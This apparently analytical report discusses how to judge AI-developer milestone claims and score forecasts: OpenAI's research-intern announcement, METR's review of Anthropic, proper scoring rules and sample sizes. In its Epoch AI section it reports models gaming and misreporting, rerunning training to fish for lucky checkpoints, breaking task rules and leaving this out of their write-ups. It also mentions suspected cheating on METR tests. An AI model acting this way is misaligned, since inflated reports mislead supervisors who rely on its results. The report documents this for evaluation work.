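OpenAI's "research intern" milestone is the best available case for working out how to judge whether a milestone was reached. The company named it about ten months ahead, described it again halfway through and published data when it declared success. Outsiders can therefore compare what OpenAI said it would build with what it later counted as success.

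### How the wording changed

In October 2025, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI's goal was to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models). The post didn't explain what the intern would be able to do. Human research interns often spend a whole summer on one project and see a supervisor every week or so, but some do a series of small jobs that their supervisors assign.

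By March 2026 there was more detail. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), an MIT Technology Review article that drew on an interview with Jakub Pachocki, described an "autonomous AI research intern" that would handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

OpenAI gave its full definition on September 6, 2026, in the same post that announced success. It defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that the claim depends heavily on its qualifiers. The "few days" had been public since March, but "well-defined" and "under human direction" are much less demanding than "autonomous". "Including" also means that tasks of a few days don't have to be typical. The definition no longer mentioned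 the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

This doesn't show that OpenAI lowered the bar on purpose. Interns do work under direction, and Pachocki may have meant that all along. But a forecaster in October 2025 could reasonably have pictured a three-month project, while one in March could have pictured an agent working alone for three days, and the two should have given very different probabilities.

The wording of OpenAI's next goal is also changing. In October 2025, Altman called it a "true" automated AI researcher. The September post describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision". Anyone who wants to check in March 2028 whether OpenAI met the goal should agree on the criteria with OpenAI now.

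### What OpenAI's evidence measures

Most of the numbers in OpenAI's post measure how much its staff use AI, while the milestone's definition is about what the system can do. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of one AI agent running. Use had grown very fast, since agents' total running time had been below human working time until June. But three agents that spend a workday on an approach that doesn't work still add three agent-workdays.

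The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including some people who manage projects. The number of experiments per experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown.

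A slightly better sign is that researchers ask their colleagues for less help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined. Agents had apparently taken over some of this work, but answering a colleague's question about a broken experiment is only a small part of a research intern's job.

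The evidence that bears directly on the definition is how often agents succeeded and how often they needed human help. OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a human. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

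Tasks of 4–8 hours take at most one working day, while the definition mentions a few days. OpenAI also says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks lasting several days probably needed more help than these did.

The success rates have other weaknesses. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and those are probably the tasks that agents are best at. If researchers learn over six months which tasks agents usually fail at and stop assigning them, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. And an "intervention" could be anything from rescuing a failed project to answering a question that any human intern would have asked.

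OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of over sixty tasks that make up AI research and development. Epoch AI had grouped the tasks into six categories and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. OpenAI found that agents were doing more of every kind of work, but that high-level planning was still a minimal share. An agent that does little high-level planning could still count as an intern, but this would be a serious gap in an automated researcher.

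OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and warned that research as a whole would probably speed up by less than these figures. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Criteria an outsider could have fixed in advance

In October 2025, an outsider could have written resolution criteria based only on the word "intern" and asked OpenAI to correct them. The table gives one possible set, with a lenient and a strict version of each criterion.

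| Criterion | Lenient version | Strict version | Evidence OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Some tasks would take a skilled researcher at least two working days | The resolver uses a random sample of 100 such tasks that researchers set in the final month | The post's text gives an intervention figure only for 4–8 hour tasks |
| Success | The system sometimes succeeds | The researcher who set the task accepts the result at least half the time | Success rates rose, according to an AI classifier |
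| Human help | Any amount | At least half of the successes need no correction along the way | More than half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed an intervention |
| Kind of work | Writing code and running experiments is enough | The system must also interpret its results and report them accurately | Agents' use grew in every category, with little high-level planning |
| Who checks | OpenAI | Someone outside OpenAI inspects the sample | OpenAI checked its own results |

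On the lenient reading, OpenAI reached its goal, and METR's results give some independent support for this. In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted suspected cheating as failure, which gave the lower of its estimates. That is almost a day and a half of work, so the model would presumably also complete some two-day tasks.

On the strict reading, the verdict is "undetermined", though the evidence leans towards "no". The agents would probably fail the criterion on human help, since they needed frequent intervention even on tasks of a day or less. But OpenAI's figure covers six months in which agents were improving quickly, so the intervention rate could have been lower in the final month. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing August's success and intervention rates for tasks of two to five days. It has presumably already collected most of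 the data.

The choice of two days matters a lot, and it is easier to make in hindsight. An outsider who had taken "intern" to mean a summer project would have set a much higher threshold, and nothing in OpenAI's post suggests that its agents could meet it. If OpenAI had replied to the draft in October 2025, everyone would have known which threshold they were forecasting.

### Amodei and 90% of code

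In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all code by around March 2026. The first prediction is hard to judge even though it contains a number, because he didn't specify what the 90% was a share of.

If Amodei meant all the code in the world, the prediction was almost certainly wrong, although nobody keeps count. In October 2025, after the deadline, he said it had come true within Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with. That is a much narrower claim than most listeners would have understood in March.

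Even within one company, the answer depends on which lines you count. Suppose engineers add 1,000 lines to the company's shared codebase, of which AI wrote 600. They also use 4,000 lines of new scripts that they run once and throw away, of which AI wrote 3,900. AI has then written 60% of the new code the company keeps and 90% of all the new code. The pattern at Anthropic may have been similar. Redwood Research thought AI was probably writing a majority of the code Anthropic's engineers committed to the codebase, and a larger share of single-use scripts.

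The resolver would also need a rule for mixed authorship. If AI drafts a function and an engineer rewrites half of it, the resolver could count all of the lines as AI's, or only half. AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same job, which raises its share of the code without adding anything useful.

A workable criterion would have been: "In September 2025, AI generated at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its main codebases, counting any line a human edited as human." By that criterion the prediction probably failed, but only Anthropic has the records needed to check. Even with a firm answer, we wouldn't have learned much about the pace of AI research. Redwood Research cites reports from Anthropic's employees that Claude was making them only 20–40% faster while it was already writing much of their code. A register that includes a prediction like this one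 should pair it with a question about how much faster the work gets done.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Measuring that speed is hard even for people with good access. METR (2026) tried a controlled experiment in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. By February, many developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, so METR considered its results only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

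METR tried a different approach when it studied Anthropic from the inside from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked with the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

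The main public evidence is an index that combines many test results into one score for each model. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4.

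METR then had to work out what caused the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One staff member told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The result can depend on which documents the resolver has access to. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that Brinsa describes, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If the register had asked in August whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, a resolver with only the public report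 would have answered "no", while one with both versions would have found it too close to call.

Outsiders also couldn't see the unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That pattern doesn't fit the data once the internal models are included.

METR's access had limits, however. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. Anthropic also used its right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Cotra notes that the redactions include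 the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and they have some reasons to. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it reported that its team wasn't unanimous. It also disclosed that one member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, so it isn't fully independent of the companies it studies.

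Even this much access can't settle whether a milestone was reached when its threshold lies in the middle of the range the evidence supports. With a range of 1.3 to 3, METR could not say confidently whether progress had at least doubled, though it could have said much more confidently whether progress had sped up at all.

### A correct conclusion with poor support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion in a review published in May, but found that the report did not adequately support it.

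Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The report also did not address the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

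A resolver should judge whether the event happened separately from whether the developer's published evidence shows that it happened. OpenAI may well have a system that deserves to be called a research intern, even on a fairly strict definition, but its post doesn't establish that.

### Testing the ability directly

An outsider can also test the models directly instead of relying on the developer's evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique. Human researchers had recently published a good one, but neither model had seen it. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments, analyse the results and try again.

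Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

The models' reports were more flattering. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. If scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true level, even if the new method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote during its work that it was doing reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

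Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Both coming up with a research idea and carrying it out seem to be difficult for them.

This does not prove that OpenAI's announcement was false, because inventing a technique alone is an open-ended job, while OpenAI's definition requires only well-defined tasks under direction. The experiment is much more relevant to the automated researcher planned for March 2028. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the converse point that success on narrow tasks with easily checked answers reveals little about open-ended research.

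The misleading write-ups do matter for the intern, though, because it saves much less time if a supervisor has to check every result for such tricks. The write-ups are also a reason to be careful with success rates that an AI classifier produced. A human should check at least a sample of the classifier's decisions, particularly those that counted a result as a success.

Epoch AI's result is also compatible with METR's, because METR studied a company in which people choose the direction and AI helps them go faster, while Epoch AI left the models to work alone. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

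### How a resolver should decide

The rules for reaching a verdict should be public before anyone makes a forecast. Forecasters would then know who will judge the outcome, and neither side could look for a friendlier judge afterwards.

The first rule sets a deadline for the event and a later deadline for evidence about systems that existed by the first. For the research intern, the deadlines might have been September 30 and December 31, 2026. The resolver should give less weight to tests of later models but not ignore them. For example, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November, and that none met its standard for an employee. Failure by a newer OpenAI model is some evidence against the strict reading, although Epoch AI's work differs from OpenAI's and a company expects more of an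 employee than of an intern.

A panel of three or five people is safer than one resolver. At least one member should be able to evaluate technical evidence, and none should have published a forecast on the question or have money in the company. Each member writes down a verdict before the discussion, so the most confident person doesn't decide for everyone. If they still disagree, the panel publishes the vote and the minority's reasons.

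The written reasons should go through the criteria one at a time, cite the evidence for each and identify any finding that depends on secret material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR already tries to mark where non-public evidence shaped its conclusions.

Either the developer or a forecaster could appeal within 30 days, and the appeal should be heard by people who were not on the original panel. They would consider whether the panel misapplied a criterion or missed evidence that was available by the deadline. It would be too late to complain that the criteria were unfair, because everyone had the chance to object at the start. If the verdict changes, the original verdict should stay online. When METR updated its May review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, it published both versions and recommended that people read the original.

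The panel should use "undetermined" only when somebody holds evidence that could change the answer and the panel can't see it, not to avoid a difficult decision on public evidence. It should name what is missing, ask the developer for it and publish the reply, because a developer that expects a "no" has a reason to stay silent. If an evaluator with inside access has seen the evidence, the panel can record "reached, on private evidence" and name the evaluator, so that readers know whose judgement they are relying on.

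To judge the research intern milestone, the panel would ask OpenAI for the August figures on tasks of two to five days and for permission to inspect a random sample of the work. If OpenAI refused, the panel would record the strict verdict as "undetermined" and note the refusal beside it.

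## Scoring developers and outsiders against each other

Once a resolver has reached a verdict, anyone can score the developer's forecast and the outsider's against it with a few lines of arithmetic. Collecting enough results to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one is much harder.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A badly chosen scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and says so, she expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she says 0% instead, she expects only 0.30. She minimizes her expected penalty by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%.

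A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better than by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score, which squares the gap, has this property. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't play. To see why it works, call the true chance q and the forecast p. The event happens with probability q, for a penalty of (1 − p)², and otherwise the penalty is p²:

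expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, which the forecaster can't change. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants a low score should state her best estimate of q. The first term is also small, since a forecast that is off by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score. It therefore takes many questions to show that one forecaster is better than another.

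The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened). It is also proper, and lower is again better. The two rules always rank forecasters the same way on a single yes-or-no question, but their rankings can differ over several questions. They differ, for example, if one forecaster gives each of ten events a 1% chance, another gives each a 30% chance, and one of the ten happens.

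| Forecast for all ten events | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.441 |

The bolder forecaster wins on the Brier score but loses on the log score, which penalizes her heavily for the one event she had nearly ruled out. If she had said 0%, her log score would have been infinitely bad. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes this happening in the football prediction tournaments at the University of York's mathematics department, which switched to log scores after 2014. Near the end, some players gave one result a 100% probability, were wrong, and never recovered.

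Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so mathematics alone can't settle which rule to use. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. It is probably the better main score for most AI milestones, since it is easy to explain and one bad forecast can't ruin a whole record. The log score makes more sense for questions about catastrophes, where the worst mistake is to call something practically impossible and be wrong. Whoever publishes the scores should choose the rule before the forecasts come in.

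### A 50% forecast against a 6% forecast

Redwood Research took Anthropic's projection of powerful AI by early 2027 to mean about 50%, and gave 6% itself. These are the possible Brier scores:

| | Powerful AI doesn't arrive in time | Powerful AI arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outsider (6%) | 0.0036 | 0.8836 |

The developer's forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so only the outsider's score depends on the outcome. The outsider, at 6%, has the better expected Brier score if the true chance is below 28%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. With the log score, the dividing line is about 23%. If the true chance were 25%, the outsider would therefore have the better expected Brier score and the developer the better expected log score.

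A miss favours the outsider by a likelihood ratio of only 1.88 to 1 (0.94/0.50), despite the large gap between 0.25 and 0.0036. A hit would favour the developer by 8.3 to 1 (0.50/0.06). A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should be about 65% confident in the outsider's after a miss, and 89% confident in the developer's after a hit.

If the developer kept saying 50% about unrelated events, the outsider kept saying 6%, and none of the events happened, the ratios would multiply:

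| Misses in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds in the outsider's favour | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 23.5 |

The odds pass 20 to 1 after five misses, which gives a reader who started undecided about 95% confidence. One hit would cancel more than three of those misses. Adding up log scores gives the same tally, because the developer's log score on each miss is worse than the outsider's by 0.63, the natural logarithm of 1.88. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses this link more generally.

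The forecast that scores best on a single outcome may not have been the best forecast. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, considers a match in which one forecaster gives the home side a 100% chance of winning and another gives it 90%. If the home side wins, the forecaster who said 100% gets the better score. But 90% may have been exactly right, and over many such matches a forecaster who keeps saying 100% will eventually be badly wrong. Redwood Research likewise warned against concluding too much from one failed projection, though it also wanted people who had endorsed the projection to admit the failure and change their minds.

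### Milestones on the same path

The calculation for five misses assumes the events are independent, but AI milestones rarely are. On Greenblatt's timeline for Anthropic, for example, if AI can't do all research engineering by December 2026, full AI R&D automation in February and powerful AI in March will almost certainly be late too.

Suppose a developer and an outsider forecast five milestones like these. The developer gives the first a 50% chance and the outsider gives it 6%. When it fails, the miss favours the outsider by 0.94/0.50, or 1.88 to 1. The developer might then give the second only 10%, and the outsider 1%. If the second also fails, that miss favours the outsider by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. If the same is true of the remaining three, all five misses together favour the outsider by 1.88 × 1.1⁴, or about 2.8 to 1. Someone who treated the misses as independent, counting each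 as 1.88 to 1, would have got 23.5 to 1.

A scorer can avoid this mistake by asking both sides for conditional forecasts at the start, such as the chance of full AI R&D automation by February if AI still can't do all research engineering in December. If neither side will provide them, counting the whole chain as one result is safest. The same applies to OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher, since OpenAI presents the first as a step towards the second.

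Milestones in different fields can also depend on the same cause. A chip shortage could delay coding, robotics and revenue milestones at every developer in the same year, so all the optimistic forecasts would be wrong at the same time.

### Scoring a date that hasn't passed

By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI hasn't given a probability of meeting this goal. When Sam Altman announced it, he said, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

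A single yes-or-no question about March 2028 would treat a system that arrives in April 2028 the same as one that never arrives. It is better to ask each side for the probability that the system will exist by each of several fixed dates. The ranked probability score is then the average of the Brier scores for those dates:

RPS = [(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (Fₘ − Oₘ)²] / m

Here F₁ is the forecast probability that the event will have happened by the first date, O₁ is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't, and m is the number of dates. With one date, this is the ordinary Brier score, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes. The ranked score is also proper.

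Both sets of probabilities in the next table are invented. They aren't the views of OpenAI or of any real forecaster.

| Chance that the automated researcher exists by the end of March | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI" (invented) | 10% | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| "Outsider" (invented) | 3% | 20% | 45% | 65% |

Now suppose the system arrives in June 2028, three months late. It didn't exist by either of the first two dates but did by the last two, so the scores are:

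OpenAI: (0.10² + 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.10²)/4 = 0.091
Outsider: (0.03² + 0.20² + 0.55² + 0.35²)/4 = 0.116

OpenAI missed its date and still made the better forecast. The same calculation for every possible outcome gives:

| When the system arrives | "OpenAI" | "Outsider" |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2027 | 0.266 | 0.501 |
| April 2027 to March 2028 | 0.066 | 0.266 |
| April 2028 to March 2029 | 0.091 | 0.116 |
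| April 2029 to March 2030 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Later or never | 0.441 | 0.166 |

Other rules would judge an arrival in June 2028 differently. On the yes-or-no question about March 2028, the outsider wins easily, with 0.04 to OpenAI's 0.30. Applying the log score to the year of arrival gives a tie, because both sides gave a 25% chance to the year from April 2028. The ranked score favours OpenAI because OpenAI put more of its remaining probability on nearby years.

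Wheatcroft argues that a score shouldn't give credit for being close. In his simulations of football matches, the log score identified the perfect forecasts faster than the Brier score or the ranked score, which is a good reason to publish the log score as well. But a date forecast that is three months out would still be quite useful to someone preparing for automated AI research. The ranked score, which gives credit for being close, therefore seems the better main measure for dates, as long as the register also records plainly that the developer missed its target.

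The dates need to be fixed in advance, because adding several dates in 2027 would give that year more weight. A continuous version of the score covers every possible date, but it requires a forecast with a finite average, which anyone who thinks the event might never happen can't provide.

Publishing running totals while the event is still pending would be a mistake, because until it happens they always shift in favour of whoever predicted a later date. If there were no automated researcher by April 1, 2028, the first two dates would have added 0.31 to OpenAI's total and 0.04 to the outsider's, leaving OpenAI behind. But if the system then arrived in June, OpenAI would finish ahead.

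### Calibration and skill

A calibration table groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. A forecaster can look good on it even if their forecasts are useless. Suppose two people forecast the same 20 events, and ten happen. One says 50% every time. The other says 80% for ten events, of which eight happen, and 20% for the other ten, of which two happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separated likely events from unlikely ones.

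The Brier score picks up the difference, and it can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both people. Neither has any calibration error. Resolution measures how far each group's results are from the overall average. It is zero for the person who always said 50% and 0.3² = 0.09 for the other, whose score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

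Calibration tables are unreliable when each group contains few forecasts. If ten events each have a 70% chance, anywhere from four to all ten could plausibly happen. Merkle and Hartman (2018) write in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the usual ways of splitting the Brier score into components suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. They don't carry over easily to mixed topics, different time spans or updated forecasts, and a register of AI projections would have all three.

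A skill score compares the forecaster with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline scores below 0. The AI Digest respondents who forecast OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks would score about −0.03 against a baseline of always forecasting 50%.

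A tougher baseline can completely change how skilled a forecaster appears. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, some questions include the current price from a prediction market. *The copier line* compares 527 entries with simply repeating that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. For a shadow forecast, the equivalent baseline is the developer's own probability, so an outsider who copied it would have a skill of zero.

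Skill scores are useful for display but shouldn't decide prizes, because Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally not proper, even when built on a proper score. They also warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of events. A developer that projects near-certainties will get a better Brier score than one that projects difficult breakthroughs. To be ranked against each other, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to answer the same questions.

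### When there is no probability

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its writers grade them a year later. Of the 69 graded since 2018, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the events were unlikely. They're probably right, but their tally, like the one for *AI 2027*, comes without probabilities.

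Suppose a developer makes ten unrelated predictions without giving probabilities, and outsiders give each a 45% chance of coming true. The outsiders then expect 4.5 to come true, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If seven do, the developer did 1.6 standard deviations better than the outsiders expected, which is only suggestive. This method avoids guessing what probability the developer meant by "we expect". It can't show whether the developer was overconfident, because the developer never said how confident it was.

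If readers disagree about the probability a statement implies, the scorer can calculate the result at both ends of the range. Suppose they take a developer's "plausible" to mean anything from 10% to 60%, an outsider says 20%, and the event doesn't happen. The outsider scores 0.04, while the developer scores anywhere from 0.01 to 0.36, so the report shouldn't name a winner because either could have done better.

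### When the forecasts have different dates

Greenblatt published his 6% estimate in November 2025, so he had eight more months of evidence than Anthropic had when it made its statement. The gap shrinks to two months if Jack Clark's confirmation in September counts as a new statement. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, Greenblatt will score better partly because he forecast later.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* examines two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. It reports that methods that accounted for how close each forecast was to the question's resolution seemed to measure skill better than simpler methods.

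One solution is to score each side's current forecast every day and average the scores over the days when both had one. Suppose a developer says 50% for 20 months, while an outsider says 6% for the first 12 months and 40% for the last eight. If the event happens, the outsider's average squared error is (12 × 0.8836 + 8 × 0.36)/20, or 0.67. Counting only the last forecast would give the outsider 0.36 and ignore the year when it was badly wrong. The daily average still favours forecasters who update often, so the first forecasts need separate scores too.

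### How many questions a ranking needs

In a simulation by the forecasting site Metaculus, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat a perfect forecaster about 24% of the time over 50 questions. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* also reports that, even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test found a significant difference less than half the time. A difference that 100 questions might not reveal may not matter in a hobby tournament, but a developer whose probabilities are consistently 10 points too high could mislead a government.

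Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated pairs of forecasters over 100 questions. One with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 20 points 92% of the time. But when two forecasters are equally good, one can still come out ahead by chance, so a report needs a margin that luck is unlikely to explain.

MacKay gives a way to estimate how many questions it takes to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate. If their forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores over N independent questions is less than δ/√N. The expected difference is the gap between their squared errors, which is 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03 for errors of 20 and 10 percentage points. If those errors are unrelated, δ² is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Setting the expected difference to two standard deviations, with δ/√N as the standard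 deviation, gives N = 4 × 0.05/0.03², or about 220 questions.

| Typical errors of the two forecasters | Questions for a 50% chance of a clear result | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 15 points | 830 | 1,600 |
| 10 and 20 points | 220 | 440 |
| 10 and 30 points | 60 | 120 |

These figures are somewhat too high if many of the events are very likely or very unlikely, because luck then matters less. But ranking five developers takes ten comparisons, and chance alone would often produce a "clear" difference in at least one of them. Allowing for that nearly doubles the numbers in the middle column. If the worse forecasters' errors are twice as large, a reasonable estimate is about 200 independent questions to compare one developer with the outsiders and about 400 to rank five developers.

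Developers' own projections won't supply that many questions. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had only 38 resolved questions for its accuracy report three years later. Short-term questions can be produced much faster. *FutureEval spring results* describes a 2026 Metaculus tournament with 297 questions, 99 of which a team of ten professional forecasters also answered. A similar set of questions about AI could work, but only if developers agreed to answer them.

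Asking more questions each year helps only to a point, because the answers depend on some of the same things. If the results have an average correlation of r, then n questions give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 questions are equivalent to 17 independent ones, and no number of questions in one year could be equivalent to more than 20. At 100 questions a year, it would take about 12 years to reach the equivalent of 200 independent questions and about 24 to reach 400. Only a very large difference, such as errors of 10 and 30 points, might show up within four years. A yearly report is therefore unlikely to be able to rank developers in its first decade.

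### What to publish before then

The report can publish every resolved question from its first year, with both forecasts, their dates, the outcome, the scores and the likelihood ratio. It can also give the average difference in scores, with a margin of error wide enough to allow for linked questions. If the resulting range includes zero, the report should state that the results don't yet show whether developers or outsiders forecast better.

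Detecting severe overconfidence takes far fewer results than ranking forecasters. Suppose a developer gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated projections and only three come true. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 1% of the time. Ten results wouldn't show whether this developer is worse than its competitors, but they would be a good reason to discount its next 70% forecast.

The report can also show which way everyone erred, which is more useful to someone reading the next AI forecast than knowing which group scored best. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups had underestimated AI, and not only at the Mathematical Olympiad. Language models also scored higher than they had expected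 on three well-known tests, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The report should be just as careful about naming a best outsider. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points, and the winner was most often someone ranked around 100th in true accuracy. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers and so got nearly identical scores, while some of the many weaker ones got lucky. MacKay won his department's 2010 tournament by 0.002, a tenth of the margin he considers convincing, and concludes that he was probably lucky too.

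## Tracking safety goals and commitments

Outsiders usually check a developer's promise after the deadline, but a forecast can warn them while there is still time to act. Suppose a developer announces in February that it will have a new monitoring system running by the end of the year. Outside forecasters put the chance at 80% in March, 60% in June and, after the head of the project leaves, 30% in September. A regulator or a large customer can then ask what has gone wrong while the developer still has three months to fix it.

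A forecast also shows how surprising a missed goal was. If outsiders gave the goal a 90% chance, something they couldn't see probably happened, and it's worth finding out what. If they gave it 15%, well-informed people already thought the developer would probably miss it, and anyone relying on the promise would have been better off knowing that.

Publishing a forecast may change the result. If forecasters publish a 30% chance that a developer will meet a commitment on time, and embarrassment pushes the developer to meet it, the forecasters get a poor Brier score of 0.49 even though their warning worked. Nobody can tell afterwards how much the warning mattered, so it's safer to score forecasts about promises separately from forecasts about what AI will be able to do.

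### Verdicts for promises

"Met" and "missed" are too crude for promises, because developers often do part of what they said, or change the promise on the way. Six verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did everything in the original wording by the original date |
| Kept late | The developer did everything, but after the date |
| Partly kept | The developer did a substantial part by the date, but not all of it |
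| Changed before the deadline | The developer announced a new date, scope or test before the original date |
| Dropped | The developer withdrew the promise, or the date passed with little or nothing done |
| Cannot be determined | Somebody holds evidence that could settle the question, and the resolver can't see it |

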